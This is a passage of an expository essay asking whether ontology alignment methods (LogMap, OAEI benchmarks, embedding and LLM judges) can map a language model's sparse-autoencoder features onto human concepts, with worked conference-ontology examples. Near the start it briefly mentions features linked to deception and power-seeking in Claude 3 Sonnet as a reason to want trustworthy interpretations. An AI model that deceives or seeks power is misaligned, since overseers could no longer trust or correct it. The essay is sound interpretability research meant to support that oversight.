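# Can Ontology Alignment Map an AI Model's Internal Concepts onto Human Ones?

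## What is an ontology, and why do separately built ones fail to fit together?

In computer science, an ontology is a written specification of the kinds of things in a domain, such as medicine or air travel, and of the relations between them. Separate groups often write separate ontologies for the same domain. Ontology alignment, a branch of knowledge engineering, is the task of matching entries in one ontology to entries in another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, do something that looks much like alignment when they pick out a pattern in a network's internal numbers and attach a human phrase to it.

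In a well-known example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) extracted millions of such patterns from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern becomes active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in images as well as text, so they labelled it "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is a translation from the model's concepts into English, and it can be wrong. The pattern might also cover other red suspension bridges, or only the bridge as tourists write about it, or it might have no exact counterpart in English. A mistake about a bridge matters little, but Templeton and colleagues also found patterns that they connected with deception and power-seeking. Someone deciding whether to trust a model would want to know how good those translations are. Can ontology alignment, which has long dealt with translations between human systems of concepts,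 help to provide ones that such a person could rely on?

### Ontologies and conceptualizations

The word "ontology" is much older than computing. The philosophers Rudolf Göckel and Jacob Lorhard coined it independently in 1613. Smith (2003), in *Ontology*, describes the philosophical discipline as "the science of what is", which studies what kinds of things, events, qualities and relations exist in any field, and how they are structured. A philosophical ontology aims at a single classification that covers everything, and facts about the world can show that it is wrong.

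Engineers borrowed the word for something more modest. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view, held for some purpose, of the objects and concepts that people presume to exist in some part of the world and the relationships among them. There can therefore be as many ontologies as there are purposes, including a good one for astrology. Guarino and Giaretta (1995), in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases*, proposed writing "Ontology" with a capital letter for the philosophical discipline and "an ontology" for the engineer's artefact, which is what alignment works on.

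Gruber's ontologies contain names for classes, relations and functions, human-readable descriptions of what each name denotes, and formal axioms that restrict how programs may use the names. A program makes an *ontological commitment* when its observable behaviour, meaning the answers and assertions it gives, stays consistent with those axioms. Gruber required nothing of the program's internal encoding, which is sensible if the aim is to let programs exchange data. But a language model could then answer every question about bridges consistently with the axioms and still use quite different categories internally from those in the ontology.

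Guarino and Giaretta found a fault in the notion of conceptualization that Gruber had borrowed. It came from a textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, who pictured five blocks, *a* to *e*, standing in two piles on a table. Their conceptualization of the scene lists the blocks and, for each relation, the blocks that stand in it, so that "rests on the table" is just the set {*c*, *e*}. If someone restacks the blocks, the sets change, and by this definition the conceptualization changes with them. Guarino and Giaretta objected that the meaning of "rests on the table" has stayed the same throughout. They defined a conceptualization instead as a triple

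$$\langle W, D, R\rangle$$

where $W$ is a set of possible situations, $D$ is the set of objects, and $R$ is a set of relations. Each relation between $n$ objects is a function $\rho: W \to 2^{D^n}$, which takes a situation and returns the groups of objects that stand in the relation there. A concept, on this account, is a rule that picks out the right objects in every situation, including situations that nobody has looked at.

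This makes a conceptualization hard to identify from the outside. Even a long list of observed examples is consistent with many different rules, and so is a list of axioms. That is why Guarino and Giaretta weakened Gruber's definition and called an ontology only a partial account of a conceptualization. Two people can agree on every axiom in a shared ontology and still mean different things by its terms.

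### A small ontology of academic conferences

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) runs comparative tests of matching software, and one of its test domains is academic conferences. OAEI's *Conference track* (2025) contains 16 ontologies of conference organization with varied origins. Seven of them are covered by the reference alignment, the set of correspondences the organizers use to score the software. An invented ontology with six classes is enough to show an ontology's parts.

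| Class | Broader class | Definition | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | none | a human being | Ana, Ben |
| Author | Person | a person who writes at least one paper | Ana |
| Reviewer | Person | a person who writes at least one review | Ana, Ben |
| Document | none | a written text | P17, R4 |
| Paper | Document | a manuscript that someone has submitted to the conference | P17 |
| Review | Document | a written assessment of one paper | R4 |

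Instances are the individual things that belong to a class. Two relations connect the classes: a person *writes* a document, and a review *assesses* a paper. The second column records *subsumption*, the relation between a class and a broader class that contains all its members. In logical notation the entry for Author reads

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Author}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Person}(x)).$$

Some classes are also *disjoint*, meaning that nothing can belong to both. No person is a document, and no paper is a review:

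$$\forall x\,\neg(\mathrm{Paper}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Review}(x)).$$

With these axioms, a program can infer facts that nobody entered. If a user enters only "R4 assesses P17", the program can infer that P17 is a paper, and therefore a document and neither a review nor a person. Much of what "Paper" means in this system comes from its connections to the other five classes, and copying only the word would lose that meaning.

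Author and Reviewer are not disjoint, since Ana is both. Smith's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives stricter rules: a taxonomy should be a tree with a single class at the top, and two classes may overlap only if one contains the other. A traffic survey with one box for red cars and another for Chevrolets breaks the overlap rule, so it counts red Chevrolets twice. The conference ontology breaks both rules, since it also has two top classes. Smith presents the rules as an ideal and accepts that overlapping classes are useful for some purposes.

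Guarino and Giaretta also distinguish *rigid* classes, whose members belong to them for as long as they exist, from classes whose members can leave. Apple is rigid, but red thing is not, because a red thing can stop being red. Person is also rigid, whereas reviewer is better read as a role, which Ben might have at this year's conference and lack at the next. Data from a single year would not reveal the difference.

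### The Tower of Babel problem

Suppose a second conference has its own ontology, built by people who never saw the one above. Its designers use "Submission" for any manuscript that arrives and "Paper" only for one that has been accepted and published. Both uses of "Paper" are ordinary English. If someone loads the same year's records into both systems, with 200 manuscripts received and 50 accepted, the class Paper will have 200 members in the first ontology and 50 in the second. The first ontology's Paper matches the second's Submission, despite their different names.

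Designers of databases and knowledge bases use their own terms and concepts, so two systems may use one label for different meanings, or different labels for one meaning. Smith calls this the Tower of Babel problem and says the difficulties grow geometrically as more groups try to pool their information. For example, the 16 conference ontologies in the OAEI collection form 120 pairs, and each pair needs its own alignment unless all 16 groups adopt a common top-level vocabulary. *The Tower of Babel problem* (Iliadis, 2019) examines one widely used vocabulary of this kind, Basic Formal Ontology.

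A program that matched concepts by name would treat Paper as the same concept in both ontologies. If the committee had rejected P17, the match would still make P17 a Paper in the second ontology. That ontology has an axiom that every Paper appears in the proceedings, so it would follow that the rejected manuscript appears there too. The correct statement is that the second ontology's Paper is *narrower* than the first's.

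Even that depends on a decision the designers may never have written down. Authors usually revise an accepted manuscript before it is printed. If the second group treats the printed text as the same document in a later state, its Papers are a subset of the first group's. If it treats the printed text as a new document, the two classes called Paper share no members. Renaming a class doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement, because the two groups have divided up the subject differently.

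Smith reports an example from accounting, due to Guarino, of how hard such disagreements can be to resolve. American companies and companies in many other countries prepared their financial statements under different standards, which often put the same cost items into different categories of revenue and expenditure. As of 2003, nobody had managed to write an algorithm that converted statements from one standard to the other, because the conversion depended so much on changing case law and accountants' judgement. This was true even though both sides were human professionals who had published rules and could ask each other what a category meant.

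### Activations, neurons and features

A language model has no published rules. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. They contain a lot of information about what the model is doing, but the raw lists are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Before anyone can align a model's concepts with human ones, they need a way to tell where one concept stops and the next begins.

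The obvious candidates are the network's neurons, units that each output a single number. Early work on image models found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but it also found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A common explanation is *superposition*. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for very many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and fit in more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts would interfere with each other a little. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gave this hypothesis as the reason for looking at directions instead of neurons.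 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still call it a hypothesis.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has as many neurons as concepts. For example, two neurons can represent two concepts along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere, yet the first neuron's activation rises for both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses this kind of rotation away from the neurons' own axes, alongside superposition and random effects of training, and notes that nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

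Some researchers now doubt that the problem is as bad as the field assumed. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the early cases mostly on faulty network design and weak tools. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately, and estimated that roughly 90% of these ends had one main role and only 2–4% were hard to understand. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, and that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

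These percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and, as Cammarata says, on what counts as "one thing". A neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages could be doing one job or two, depending on how finely a person divides up idioms. So even the claim that a neuron stands for one concept relies on a human conceptualization.

Interpretability researchers use *feature* for whatever they propose as one of the model's concepts, whether a single neuron or a direction across many neurons.

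### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Much recent work has looked for feature directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder takes an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers and computes a code $z$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. A decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from the code:

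$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and $z_i$ is the strength with which feature $i$ is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

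$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. It includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making $z_i$ tiny and $d_i$ long.

A toy example shows the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, with one pointing along (1, 0). Set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and the bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to zero. The activation (2, 0.05) lies almost exactly along (1, 0). Two features together can rebuild it perfectly, with a total loss of about 0.209. The direction (1, 0) alone, with strength 1.95, leaves a small error but has a lower total loss of 0.200,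 so the sparser description is chosen. Its strength is 1.95, although 2 would be more accurate. This shrinkage is a known side effect of the penalty, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer designs that try to avoid it.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The part of the activations that the SAEs didn't reconstruct was still part of the model's computation, and may include concepts that nobody has listed.

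The formula for $\mathcal{L}$ rewards accuracy and sparsity, and has no term for human concepts. After surveying 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that accuracy and sparsity don't determine whether the resulting features match any particular structure.

### Where feature labels come from

Training doesn't name the features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, and someone named it after looking at what activates it. Because there are millions of features, researchers leave most of this work to another language model. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, writes a short explanation of them. The judge then uses the explanation to predict whether the feature's activation will exceed a threshold in each of a new set of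 passages. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Templeton and colleagues checked a handful of features differently. They had Claude 3 Opus rate many tokens on how well the feature's label matched the text that activated it, from 0 for an irrelevant label to 3 for one that cleanly identifies the text. They chose these features for their straightforward interpretations and did not present them as typical.

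Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that a label written from top examples describes what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents. They instead insert the feature's direction into a language model that they have trained to describe such directions, without using example texts. With their largest model, the new labels agreed with the example-based ones for 56% of a broad sample of features whose existing labels had passed a strict quality filter. The other 44% are hard to interpret because the reference labels came from top examples, so either label could be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every feature description as a hypothesis about when the feature will be active or what it will do, which seems right for both kinds of label.

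Labelled dictionaries are no longer the only approach. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model to turn a whole activation into a passage of text and another to rebuild the activation from that text, without using separate features. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely to work with nearer-term uses in safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). SAE features are still the natural place to try ontology alignment because, like the classes of an ontology, they form a list of separate items.

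### What a mapping would have to supply

| | Conference ontology | SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Items | six classes that people chose | up to millions of directions that training produced |
| Names | part of the specification | phrases that a person or a model adds afterwards |
| Membership | yes or no | a strength of zero or more |
| Examples | the records that users enter | any text that someone runs through the model |
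| Subsumption and disjointness | written as axioms | nowhere stated |

The last row raises the question of whether features form an ontology at all. Even if they do, a label does much less than an alignment would. Imagine a feature whose strongest examples all come from discussions of published research, and which a judge model has labelled "academic papers". Those examples fit the first conference's Paper, which includes rejected manuscripts. They fit the second conference's Paper equally well, and they might fit something that neither group has a word for, such as text in a scholarly tone. To turn the label into a correspondence that someone could rely on, a mapping would have to supply at least the following:

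1. The exact item on the model's side, including the layer and the dictionary. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on one layer of one model give three different lists of candidates.
2. The relation. "Academic papers" might be equivalent to a human class, narrower, broader, or merely overlapping with it.
3. A threshold. P17 either is a paper or isn't, while a feature can be faintly active, so someone has to say how much activation counts.
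4. The inputs on which the correspondence holds. If a concept is a rule that covers every situation, as Guarino and Giaretta argued, agreement on English web pages leaves open what happens in Japanese, in computer code, or in a conversation designed to confuse the model.
5. The omissions on both sides: human classes for which nobody has found a feature, and features for which nobody has a word.
6. A result that would show the correspondence to be wrong. For the feature labelled "academic papers", a batch of rejected manuscripts would be a fair place to start.

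## How do ontology alignment methods find correspondences, and how accurate are they?

Ontology alignment has a standard notation for a proposed match. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, write a correspondence as

$$\langle e_1, e_2, r, c\rangle$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are entities (classes, relations or instances) from the two ontologies. The relation $r$ is typically equivalence (≡), "narrower than" (⊑) or "broader than" (⊒). The confidence $c$ is usually a number between 0 and 1. The International Workshop on Ontology Matching (2025), the field's annual meeting, defines an alignment as a set of correspondences between entities with related meanings.

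Take the two conferences again, and suppose that the second ontology has seven classes and that its designers treat a printed paper as the same document as the manuscript. A correct alignment would then look like this:

| First conference | Relation | Second conference |
|---|---|---|
| Person | ≡ | Person |
| Author | ≡ | Contributor |
| Reviewer | ≡ | Referee |
| Document | ≡ | Document |
| Paper | ≡ | Submission |
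| Review | ≡ | Review |
| Paper | ⊒ | Paper |

The notation has no place to record the inputs on which a correspondence holds, because an equivalence between two classes is supposed to hold for every possible member. The confidence is whatever score the matching program computes, and it isn't necessarily checked against how often the program is right. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues report in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* that five of the seven systems in the conference test gave every correspondence a confidence of 1.0, including the wrong ones.

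Some classes have no single counterpart. If the first ontology also recorded decisions, the second conference's Paper would match an expression built from several of its entities (the subscripts show which ontology each entity comes from):

$$\mathrm{Paper}_2 \equiv \mathrm{Paper}_1 \sqcap \exists\,\mathrm{hasDecision}_1.\mathrm{Acceptance}_1$$

In words, this is a paper that has an acceptance among its decisions. Such a match is a *complex correspondence*.

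### The evidence that matchers use

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a matcher can use from a curated ontology: labels, hierarchy, instances and axioms. Many systems also use knowledge from outside the two ontologies being aligned.

Alignment methods usually start by comparing names. A program that looks for identical names would correctly pair Person, Document and Review, but would wrongly treat the two classes called Paper as equivalent. Less strict programs count the single-letter edits needed to turn one name into another. "Reviewer" becomes "Review" with two deletions but needs four edits to become "Referee", so a program that compares only spelling would rate Reviewer as closer to Review, which is a document, than to its synonym Referee. Other programs count shared words, or use synonyms where the ontology's designers have recorded them.

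The hierarchy can correct some of these mistakes. *LogMap* (Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau, 2011) uses a principle of locality, which holds that if two classes match, the classes around them probably match too. Reviewer and Referee are both under Person, while Review is under Document, so their positions support matching Reviewer with Referee. Position helps less with the first conference's Paper, because the second ontology has both Submission and Paper somewhere below Document.

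Shared instances do separate those two. If both databases hold the same year's records, a matcher can divide the number of members that two classes share by the number that belong to either. The first conference's Paper and the second's Submission have the same 200 members, so their overlap is 200/200, or 1. The two classes called Paper share 50 members out of 200, an overlap of 0.25. All 50 members of the smaller class belong to the larger one, which suggests the relation "narrower". But this method requires knowing which records describe the same manuscript. And in a year when the committee accepted everything, the second conference's Submission and Paper would have the same members, which would wrongly suggest that the classes are equivalent.

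Axioms can rule out combinations of correspondences. Suppose a matcher pairs Person with Person and also pairs Reviewer with Review because their names are similar. Every reviewer would then be both a person and a document. No person is a document, so the class Reviewer could have no members, and at least one of the correspondences must be removed.

A third ontology can serve as a bridge. If a publisher's vocabulary lists "manuscript" with the synonyms "paper" and "submission", a matcher can link the first conference's Paper to the second's Submission even though the names share no words. The same bridge would also link the second conference's Paper to "manuscript", so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of "paper".

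Text embeddings measure similarity without needing anyone to have written down the synonyms. A language model turns each label into a list of numbers, and the matcher compares two such lists $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Matcha, a system described in *Matcha results in OAEI 2025* (Silva, Faria and colleagues, 2025), does this with both labels and synonyms, and also uses matchers for names, strings, words, instances and bridging ontologies. "Reviewer" and "Referee" should be close together because people use them in similar sentences. "Reviewer" and "Author" may be fairly close for the same reason, and the matcher can't determine from the cosine which relation holds.

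Finally, a matcher can ask a language model. Lushnei and colleagues give the model two names, each with a broader category and, in some versions, synonyms, and ask for a true-or-false answer on whether the names mean the same thing. One of their examples pairs "alveolus epithelium", listed under "lung epithelium" in a mouse anatomy ontology, with "Alveolar_Epithelium", listed under "Epithelium" in a human one. The broader categories differ, but a model trained on text about lungs can use knowledge that neither ontology contains.

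### Scoring an alignment

To score a system, organizers compare its alignment $M_S$ with a reference alignment $M_{RA}$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M_S \cap M_{RA}|}{|M_S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M_S \cap M_{RA}|}{|M_{RA}|}, \qquad F = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of proposed correspondences that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct correspondences that the system found. The F-measure is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Most OAEI tracks score only equivalences, although the 2025 campaign added a track for other relations. The table above contains six equivalences. A matcher that pairs identical names proposes four, of which three are correct, so its precision is 3/4 = 0.75, its recall is 3/6 = 0.5 and its F-measure is 0.6.

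The F-measure counts every error equally, so pairing the two classes called Paper would lower the score no more than any other wrong pair, even though it would put 150 rejected manuscripts into the proceedings.

Many systems also limit each class to one match, since two classes in the same ontology seldom mean exactly the same thing. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) used a version of this rule called stable matching, which chooses pairs so that no two classes would both score higher with each other than with their current matches. On the mouse and human anatomy ontologies, removing the rule lowered the F-measure from 0.832 to 0.728, while changing the weights on the different kinds of evidence moved it by less than 0.004. The rule suits equivalence, but if it were applied to all relations, it would stop the first conference's Paper from having both an equivalent and a narrower class in the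 other ontology.

### How LogMap chooses correspondences

LogMap, in development since 2011, combines most of these kinds of evidence. The original version started from nearly identical names and worked outward through the two hierarchies to look for more matches. LogMap 2, described in *Large-scale Interactive Ontology Matching* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2012), instead collects a large pool of candidates at the start and then narrows it down. One of the paper's tests used the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA), with 78,989 classes, and the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI), with 66,724. These form about 5.3 billion possible pairs, too many to examine one at a time.

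LogMap 2 first builds an index for each ontology that lists sets of words and the classes whose names contain them. When a set of words appears in both indexes, every class listed under it in one becomes a candidate match for every class listed under it in the other. The word "acinus" gives NCI's Liver acinus three candidates in FMA: Mixed acinus, Serous acinus and Hepatic acinus. This step reduces 5.3 billion possible pairs to 19,151 candidates. Most of these are wrong, but they include 93% of the reference alignment. LogMap 2 adds no candidates later, so it cannot recover the other 7%.

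It then cuts both ontologies down to the parts relevant to the candidates, which speeds up the logical checks, and selects the *reliable* candidates. The two classes in a reliable pair must have almost identical names, and a neighbour of one must be a candidate match for a neighbour of the other. The second condition helps rule out pairs that share a name but not a meaning, such as "Trapezoid", which is a bone in FMA and a polygon in NCI. A logical check removes a few pairs that cause contradictions, leaving 2,256.

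LogMap 2 then discards candidates that contradict the reliable pairs. In a test with a lung cancer ontology, this kept it from pairing Bronchoscopist with Bronchoscopy, a mistake like pairing Reviewer with Review. It also discards candidates that match a class above one member of a reliable pair to a class below the other. At the same time, it revises its similarity scores. FMA lists "Hepatic stem cell" and "Liver stem cell" as synonyms, so LogMap 2 raises the score for Hepatic acinus and Liver acinus, even though the words "Hepatic" and "Liver" look nothing alike.

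More than 16,000 candidates drop out in this way, leaving 852 that are not clear-cut. LogMap 2 can put these to an expert, most promising first, or settle them with rules of thumb. A last logical check follows. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues report the scores along the way:

| FMA and NCI | Correspondences | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 19,151 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
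| Reliable pairs after the check | 2,256 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Final result, fully automatic | 2,658 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Final result, expert who is never wrong | not reported | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The "expert" was a program that looked up the reference alignment. Even with correct answers to all 852 questions, recall reached only 84%, although the candidates had included 93% of the reference alignment. The difference is about 260 correct correspondences that LogMap 2 discarded without submitting them to the "expert".

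### Language models as judges

LogMapLLM, a 2025 variant of LogMap, uses a language model to judge uncertain correspondences. On the anatomy ontologies there were 259 of these, and plain LogMap accepted them all, though only 165 were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models that Lushnei and colleagues tried, accepted about 157 of the 165 correct correspondences and rejected about 70 of the 94 wrong ones.

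Averaged over nine biomedical tasks, precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851 and recall fell slightly from 0.691 to 0.683. The F-measure rose modestly from 0.737 to 0.749, about what LogMap gets with a simulated expert who is wrong 20% of the time. A judge that is given only LogMap's candidates can reject bad ones but can't add any that LogMap missed. Intermediate ontologies can supply missed candidates. *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LogMapBio, a variant that looks up such ontologies in an online repository, had the best average rank in the 2025 biomedical track, followed by LogMapLLM.

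The answers also depend on how the question is written. The small open model Qwen3-8b accepted 82.5% of the correct pairs in the anatomy task when the question was in ordinary English and included synonyms. It accepted 8.2% when the question presented the same kind of information as a structured list without the synonyms.

In all such tests, a model may have seen the answers in training, because OAEI publishes many of its reference alignments. Lushnei and colleagues checked for this by giving a model only the identifiers of two classes, without their names. The model did no better than chance, so it probably had not memorized the reference alignments. It could still have read medical texts that use the two names interchangeably, but that is legitimate background knowledge for a matcher.

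Results on harder tests have been worse. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites work by Macilenti and colleagues (2024), who tested a prompting method that had done well on OAEI's tests on a larger, unpublished alignment. It lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs where one concept is broader than the other. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) asked two models 12 questions about the most general classes of some defence ontologies. Some of these ontologies treat a person as extended in time, so the right match for a whole human life is a class of histories, which belongs with events and processes. Neither model found that match. The models answered correctly where comparing names would also have worked, but failed where the ontologies really disagreed. Twelve questions are very few, and the models in this test and in Lushnei and colleagues' were small or cheap, so a stronger model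 might well do better. The pattern is still worrying, because an alignment is most useful where two ontologies disagree.

### Results on the standard tests

OAEI's latest full report covers 2025. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) keeps many of the same tracks and set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for the final papers on each system. The 2025 scores, from Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues, were as follows:

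| Track | Task | Identical names only (F) | Best system (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy and 3,304 of human anatomy | 0.766 | 0.941 (Matcha) |
| Conference | seven conference ontologies, in 21 pairs | 0.53 | 0.65 (ALIN) |
| MultiFarm | different conference ontologies in different languages | not reported | 0.44 (LSMatch-Multilingual) |
| Complex, conference part | expressions that combine several entities | not reported | no correct complex correspondences (Matcha) |

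Much of the high Anatomy score comes from easy matches. Pairing identical names finds 62% of the reference alignment with almost no errors. The organizers therefore also report recall+, the share of correspondences between differently named concepts that a system finds. Matcha's recall+ is 0.82, LogMapBio's is 0.766, and LogMapLLM's is 0.588, slightly below plain LogMap's 0.602.

On Conference, ALIN finds about two-thirds of the correct correspondences (recall 0.685), and more than a third of its proposals are wrong (precision 0.647). A separate track lets systems question a simulated user. When that user never errs, ALIN's precision on Conference rises to 0.903, but its recall rises only to 0.703. As with LogMap, judging candidates correctly can't recover matches that never became candidates.

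The result for complex correspondences is harder to interpret because Matcha was the only entrant in the conference part, and formatting may account for some of its failure. Some of its expressions intersected a class directly with a relation, which the required file format doesn't allow. On other versions of the task, the organizers measured how many edits it takes to turn a system's answer into the reference. Matcha scored 0.591 on its best pair of conference ontologies under a measure that treats the answers as graphs. That measure also gives credit for simple one-to-one matches, and OAEI (2025) suggests that this is why Matcha scored high. Under a measure based on the tree structure of the expressions, Matcha scored zero on the same pair. An older system, CANARD, scored 0.256 there with the help of added instances.

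### Why scores fall as shared vocabulary disappears

The anatomy ontologies share much of their vocabulary, partly because people had already harmonized them by hand. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) attributes the many trivial matches to this harmonization and says that the rest need careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge. Anatomists also use technical terms fairly consistently. Of the pairs with identical names, 99.7% are correct matches in the anatomy ontologies, compared with 76% in the conference ontologies, which use ordinary words such as "paper". Pairs with identical names make up only 41% of the conference reference alignment. Rovai's system used the same method on both and scored 0.832 on Anatomy and 0.438 on Conference.

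Anatomy and Conference differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that vocabulary is the cause. MultiFarm comes closer to a controlled experiment. It translates the conference ontologies into 12 languages and uses reference alignments from the Conference track. Only the names change, while the classes, hierarchy and axioms stay the same. Measured against the version of the reference alignment that MultiFarm uses, LogMap's recall was 0.58 on the English ontologies and 0.10 on MultiFarm. Precision stayed high, at 0.81 and 0.87 respectively. The comparison is rough because the scored part of MultiFarm covers only some of the ontology pairs, but the drop in recall is very large.

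A test on two archaeology vocabularies gave a similar result. LogMap's F-measure was 0.73 when both vocabularies used German labels, and 0.10 when one used German and the other English.

These failures occur because LogMap finds candidates through shared words and uses the hierarchy and axioms only to accept or reject them. Without shared words, it has no reliable pairs to start from, and a class's neighbours don't help if they are unmatched too. Systems with multilingual language models can do better because the model in effect translates the terms, but LSMatch-Multilingual still found only 30% of the correspondences.

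Shared words can also lead to wrong matches. OAEI's *2025 Campaign* (2025) reports that the organizers of a track on ontologies of recycling and the re-use of materials examined the wrong answers and concluded that string matching alone could be misleading. Silva and colleagues say that most of Matcha's errors in that track involved entities with the same name.

Complex correspondences are harder to find because the expression on one side usually has no name, and matchers use names to choose candidates for simple matches. There are also far more candidates. An ontology with 50 classes has 50 single classes that could match the second conference's Paper. If it also has 30 relations, there are 50 × 30 × 50 = 75,000 expressions of the form "an A that has relation r to some B", and longer expressions are possible. A matcher needs some way to guess which few of these to consider.

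### What the methods take for granted

All these systems begin by reading a list of entities, so a matcher could start work on a dictionary of SAE features, which is also a list. But feature labels are usually weaker evidence of meaning than the class names in a human ontology. A designer chooses a class's name, so the name is evidence of what the designer meant, even if people use words differently. A feature's label is usually a judge model's guess. If a matcher pairs a feature labelled "academic papers" with the class Paper because the words are similar, the match has no support beyond the passages the judge read. Some of that evidence is also lost, because the label is shorter than the passages and may describe them badly.

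LogMap also relies on stated relations between concepts, both to tell the bone from the polygon and to reject the match between Bronchoscopist and Bronchoscopy. A feature dictionary doesn't include any such relations, so someone would first have to establish that one feature is broader than another, or that two features exclude each other.

Matching concepts by their shared instances is easier to apply to an AI model because it needs neither labels nor a hierarchy. Researchers can run 200 manuscripts through the model, record which ones activate a feature above a chosen threshold, and compare those with the members of a human class. A match can be misleading, though, because the sample may contain no manuscript on which the feature and the class differ.

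The accuracy figures depend on reference alignments, which are hard to make even between human ontologies. For Anatomy, two specialists in mouse genetics supplied a first version, and another researcher later corrected problems in the data. For Conference, the organizers also asked a group of people about each correspondence and scored systems against the ones that at least half of them accepted. Under that standard, ALIN's recall rose from 0.70 to 0.81 and its precision fell from 0.66 to 0.61, although its answers were the same because its confidences were all 1.0. These people could read the definitions in both ontologies and, in principle, ask the designers what they meant, but no designer decided what an SAE feature should cover. An expert could still write a reference alignment for features, but would have to work from the same activations and labels as the matcher, so a high score might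 mean only that the two had interpreted them the same way.

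## How can a partial mapping mislead when people wrote both ontologies?

An alignment rarely covers everything in the two ontologies it connects. This does little harm if its users know what it leaves out, but an alignment is usually only a list of correspondences, so they have to guess what the gaps mean. Human ontologies are useful for studying the resulting mistakes because their designers wrote down axioms, which a program can use to work out what an alignment implies and catch some of the errors.

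### Omissions, overstated matches and hidden conditions

A mapping can be partial because it leaves concepts out. Suppose the second conference has a class for desk rejections, manuscripts that the chairs turn down without sending to reviewers, and the first conference has no such class. The alignment then has no line for desk rejections. Someone who merges the two databases and counts desk rejections will get the second conference's number and could easily take it for the total. The gap would look the same if the first conference had the class under another name and the matcher missed it. Such misses are common. LogMap missed 44% of the correct correspondences on the 2025 Conference track.

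A mapping can also overstate a match by recording two classes as equivalent when they only overlap or one is narrower, as with the two conferences' classes called Paper. This is usually worse than an omission, because programs then carry every record and axiom over from one class to the other.

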